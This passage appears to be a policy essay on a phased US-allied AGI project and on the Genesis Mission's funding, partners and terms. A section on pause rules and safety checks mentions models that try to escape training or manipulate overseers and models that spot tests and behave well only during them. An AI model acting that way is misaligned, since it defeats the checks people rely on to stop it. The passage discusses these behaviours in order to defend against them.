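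| 2. Run the pilot | Whether to train a model together | Outside experts have tried and failed to steal a dummy set of weights; all members accept the vetting rules | Members learn of major decisions afterward or keep asking for security exceptions |
| 3. Scale up | Whether to build a larger cluster | The pilot's model is close to the best private ones; testers finished their work before release | Members approve the next cluster before they see the pilot's results |
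| 4. Fold in remaining projects | Whether the project gets first or sole claim on the best chips | Several training runs without theft or serious abuse; inspectors have overruled managers at least once | Companies join only because they can't buy chips elsewhere |
| 5. Make agreements with adversaries | What to disclose and which limits to accept | Both sides have tried the inspection methods on real data centers | Either side blocks inspections or hides a training run |

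In the first phase, companies would probably have already ordered the newest chips by the time the governments agreed on terms. Belfield therefore proposes that the project promise to buy the next generation of chips, through what is known as an advance market commitment. This would secure a place in the queue, but members would have to commit large sums before they had ever worked together. The US government would mainly contribute land, permits, electricity and security, and companies would supply the expertise. Belfield also considers spreading the cluster over several countries, but lists slower training as one of the drawbacks. In an experiment he cites, a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train this way.

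Belfield's pilot would be large, because he wants it to produce a frontier model. He projects that the cluster for such a model in about 2028 would have the computing power of a million H100 chips, draw 1 gigawatt and cost $10 billion to $100 billion. Governments would find it hard to abandon a pilot that expensive.

A cheaper pilot could train a model a generation or two behind the frontier. The model would be a less attractive target for spies, so keeping its weights safe would prove less. The pilot would still be a better first step, because companies have already shown that a large cluster can train a good model, but nobody knows whether several governments can agree on vetting, share records and keep a single copy of the weights.

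Belfield models the third phase on CERN, whose members built a series of ever larger particle accelerators and decided on each one separately. He expects the AI project to face such a decision every one to two years. Each new cluster would create jobs and contracts that depended on the next one, so stopping would become harder even if the results were poor. The people who would run the pilot's successor should therefore not judge the pilot.

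Phase 4 is the hardest to reverse. Other developers could still buy the project's older chips, build smaller models or adapt the project's models. But Belfield thinks the number of frontier projects might fall from about four to one, and he accepts that this could stifle different approaches. If the remaining project then did badly, the rival teams would already have dispersed. Members could reasonably stop after phase 3 and let the joint project compete with private ones.

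Belfield puts agreements with adversaries last, presumably because a project has to exist before anyone can inspect it. But by then China would have watched the project grow through four phases without any assurances. The members could start notifying China of training runs during the pilot, when they would have the least to hide.

The plan is slow. If the talks took two years, and the pilot and one round of scaling took one to two years each, the project would reach phase 4 after four to six years, which is much longer than the current American lead. The plan suits people who think AGI is at least several years away. If AGI were to arrive by 2028, most of the agreements would need to be in place already.

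### Keeping the option to stop

Belfield's phases let members stop if the partnership works badly, but members might also have to stop because the AI itself is too dangerous, even if the partnership works well. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) takes no position on whether a US government project should exist, but she recommends that the leaders of such a project keep the option of abandoning rapid AGI development if they find compelling evidence that they can't do it safely.

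Leaders can easily promise this and then find reasons to continue, so it helps to agree on the conditions for a pause beforehand. Hastings-Woodhouse's proposals amount to pausing when:

- a model crosses a danger threshold set in advance, for instance by being able to guide an amateur through making and using a biological weapon;
- staff suspect that a model is trying to escape its training environment or manipulate the people overseeing it;
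- the technical team can't show that the next step is acceptably safe;
- researchers clearly can't develop good enough tests in time;
- the president orders a halt, perhaps because of a crisis with a rival state.

Any member of the technical staff could stop a training run through one designated colleague. That colleague would have no contact with the model, so the model could not persuade them not to stop the run. Staff would have to justify the pause within about an hour, and longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. Toyota gives its factory workers similar authority to stop the production line.

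Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that a saboteur could misuse this power, but honest mistakes should cause little delay. If 100 people each mistakenly stopped training for an hour once a year, the project would lose about four days a year.

The planned checks come at four points: before the main training starts, after it ends, before the project uses the model internally, and before the model gets more access or computing power. At each point, the technical team would present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is below an agreed limit. American nuclear regulators set a comparable limit, requiring reactor designers to show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. The project could continue only if a supermajority of an expert board agreed, which puts the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead.

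Four checks may protect less than they seem to. Suppose each one misses a dangerous model 30 percent of the time. If the errors were independent, all four would miss it less than 1 percent of the time. But some models can recognize when someone is testing them, and one that behaved well only during tests might pass all four. In the worst case, the chance that all four miss it would still be 30 percent. A different kind of test, such as examining the model's internal workings, could therefore be more useful than a fifth check of the same kind.

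Hastings-Woodhouse concludes that pauses will probably be necessary, because nobody can yet make a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's. She thinks a single government project could hold to its thresholds more easily than competing companies can. Such a project would face less pressure from competition at home, but fear of China would still put pressure on the board to relax the thresholds. She wants Congress to give the board binding authority, which would help it resist that pressure.

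A joint project could also use the board to give allies a limited veto. If six of nine members had to approve each step, four allied members voting together could stop a training run, but they could not control the rest of the project or force a run to start.

### What the Genesis Mission builds

President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". It directs the Energy Department to build the American Science and Security Platform, which connects supercomputers, federal scientific data, AI models and robotic laboratories. Researchers could use AI agents on the platform to test hypotheses and automate parts of their work.

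The stated aim is scientific discovery, and the order does not mention AGI. This is easy to miss in more recent announcements. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) calls AI "super intelligence", as Trump's September order requires, but none of the projects it describes is an attempt to build a superintelligence. They include a simulation of a fusion device, a database of RNA structures and microchips for use in space.

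The Mission also relies on companies for its most capable general models. According to the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Models Team*, the Mission's agents run on frontier models from American companies, which the department tunes for its own work. The department separately trains specialized models on scientific data. In August it began working on open-weight models, which anyone can download. Its partner for the first, Genesis-Science-1, is Arcee AI, a small American developer (Department of Energy, 2026). Releasing weights publicly is close to the opposite of Belfield's pilot, which must protect its weights against foreign states.

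The program includes some military work. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) lists faster design and testing of parts for conventional and nuclear weapons among the research challenges. Allied researchers can join the fusion or biology teams without access to the weapons work. A frontier model would be harder to divide up, because the same model can help with all of these subjects.

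### The money and the companies

| Source | Commitment | What it consists of |
|---|---|---|
| US agencies | More than $5 billion | Research awards, data, facilities and other support |
| 11 partners from the technology sector | $2.4 billion | AI tools and computing credits |
| Japan | $500 million over five years | Research funding, computing, facilities and expertise |

Twenty federal agencies have committed to the Genesis Mission, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026), though the White House says only "more than 15". In July the Energy Department chose its first 278 projects. By October there were 297, including 12 larger awards worth $159 million.

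The commitments in the table total about $8 billion, some of it spread over several years. An AI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, to which the White House has compared the Mission, would spend about 15 times as much in its peak year alone.

Companies take part through the Genesis Mission Consortium, which the department set up in February 2026. It helps members find partners and organizes working groups on subjects such as AI models, data and computing. By July its members were 41 companies, nonprofits and philanthropic organizations, plus the national laboratories and weapons sites, according to the Department of Energy (2026).

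The $2.4 billion came in October. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* that Nvidia pledged $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million, and that other contributors included Anthropic and Google. Credits probably cost a company less to provide than their stated value, and they introduce thousands of scientists to its products.

Companies that contribute can also receive public money. IBM is providing up to $50 million in access to quantum computers and leads one of the funded projects, according to GovConWire. Wilkinson notes that the first 278 teams included more companies than universities, national laboratories or nonprofits. Companies may have to pay at least 20 percent of the costs of research and 50 percent for demonstration or commercial work, according to MIT's *DOE Genesis Webinar AI Summary* (2026), which is AI-generated and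 may contain mistakes.

So the Mission has shown that frontier developers will work with a government program on terms they like, keeping their weights, customers and control over training. Belfield's later phases would involve giving up some of that control, and a donation of credits is poor evidence that developers would agree to that.

### Japan's partnership

Japan joined the Genesis Mission in June 2026 as its first international partner. The US Department of Energy says 11 joint teams link 12 of its national laboratories with 12 Japanese research institutions. The teams will work on quantum computing, fusion, biotechnology, materials, particle physics and automated laboratories, and can use supercomputers in both countries, including Japan's Fugaku.

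Each government plans to invest $500 million, but not all of it is new money. Darío Gil, who directs the Mission, explains in FedScoop's *US, Japan enter $1B strategic partnership to fuel Genesis Mission efforts* that the figure reflects computing, data, facilities and expertise. This is a sensible way for two scientific powers to cooperate, but the sum is hard to compare with a cash contribution to a frontier cluster.

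Gil expected to announce more countries in 2026 and said they would be strong American allies with democratic values. The White House promised further international news in July. But the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025), the program's main web page, named no second partner when the department updated it in mid-September, and Wilkinson mentioned none in October. A second partner would show whether the United States offers allies standard terms or bargains with each one separately. The Netherlands would be an especially informative case because it has declined to sign the Pax Silica declaration.

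### Terms on data, ownership, security and control

Outside partners must follow American rules on classified information, privacy and export controls, and the order calls for strict vetting of everyone who uses the platform. The agreement with Japan goes further than many security partnerships, because it gives researchers from each country the same permissions as the other country's own researchers. To carry it out, the two governments will have to decide whether American officials vet Japanese researchers or rely on Japan's checks, as the Manhattan Project relied on Britain's.

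Important terms were still open when the partnership began. A Japanese vice-minister said at the signing event that officials were still discussing how to handle and share important data. The order requires the energy secretary to set clear policies on who owns and can sell inventions, including those that come from AI-directed experiments. But the Department of Energy's *Sample OT and Project Agreements for DE FOA 0003612 REV1a* leaves the division of intellectual property between collaborators to a separate agreement for each project. This flexibility suits hundreds of small research teams, but it would not suit a frontier project, because its members would all have claims on the same model.

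American officials make the main decisions. The energy secretary sets priorities within the department, and the president's science adviser leads the Mission across the government. The order gives partners no vote. Under its only provision for other countries, the adviser is to look for opportunities for scientific collaboration "to the extent appropriate". The order also creates no rights that anyone could enforce against the United States in court.

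Such an arrangement soon proved limited. Eight days after the announcement with Japan, the Commerce Department issued an export order on Anthropic's models that applied to Japan as it did to every other country. Joint research teams could presumably have used other models. But one department's promise of equal treatment did not bind another, and Genesis depends on commercial models that Washington could restrict again.

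### What Genesis can show about a joint AGI project

Genesis most resembles the beginning of Belfield's first phase. It has public money, companies and an ally, but no agreement to train a frontier model together. Its grants are a little like his third phase, since teams can win a larger award after their approach succeeds on a small scale. But these awards expand research projects and don't commit anyone to a larger training run. Genesis has no equivalent of the pilot, merging developers or agreements with adversaries.

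| Genesis can test | Genesis cannot test |
|---|---|
| Whether Congress and Japan keep paying after the first year | Whether allies would pay tens of billions of dollars |
| Whether foreign researchers really get equal access | Whether the United States would share its most dangerous models |
| Whether laboratories and companies can agree on ownership | Whether companies would give up control of their main product |
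| Whether vetting delays joint research | Whether a joint project could keep its weights from China |

Through Genesis, the United States has attracted allied money and company tools without giving up any control, so supporters of a national project are right that this can work at Genesis's scale. But Japan is sharing the cost of ordinary research in return for access to American laboratories. It might demand much more before helping Washington build an AI that could dominate Japan as well.

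People who oppose any AGI project can argue that Genesis already offers many of the scientific benefits with much less danger. That is a good argument against building AGI for science, but not against building it for military reasons. Genesis also does nothing to slow the companies whose models it uses.

The evidence will be useful only if outsiders can see it. The energy secretary must report to the president each year on results and partnerships, starting by 24 November 2026, but the order does not require him to publish these reports. The most useful figures would be how long Japanese researchers wait for approval, how many joint projects stall over data or ownership, and how much of each government's $500 million is new spending.

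The United States and Japan could also use Genesis to run a small version of the missing pilot. They could train a model well behind the frontier, keep its weights in one American laboratory and give inspectors from both countries the same records. The Department of Energy may not need a new building for this. Its *DOE Genesis Mission Launched* (2026) lists Solstice, a supercomputer the department is developing with Nvidia and Oracle. The planned machine would have 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, giving it at least as much computing power as Belfield projected for a frontier cluster in 2025.

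During the run, the two governments could hold an unannounced drill in which a junior researcher asks for a halt. They would learn how quickly training stops, who tries to restart it, and whether the Americans tell the Japanese inspectors about the halt or leave them to find out for themselves.
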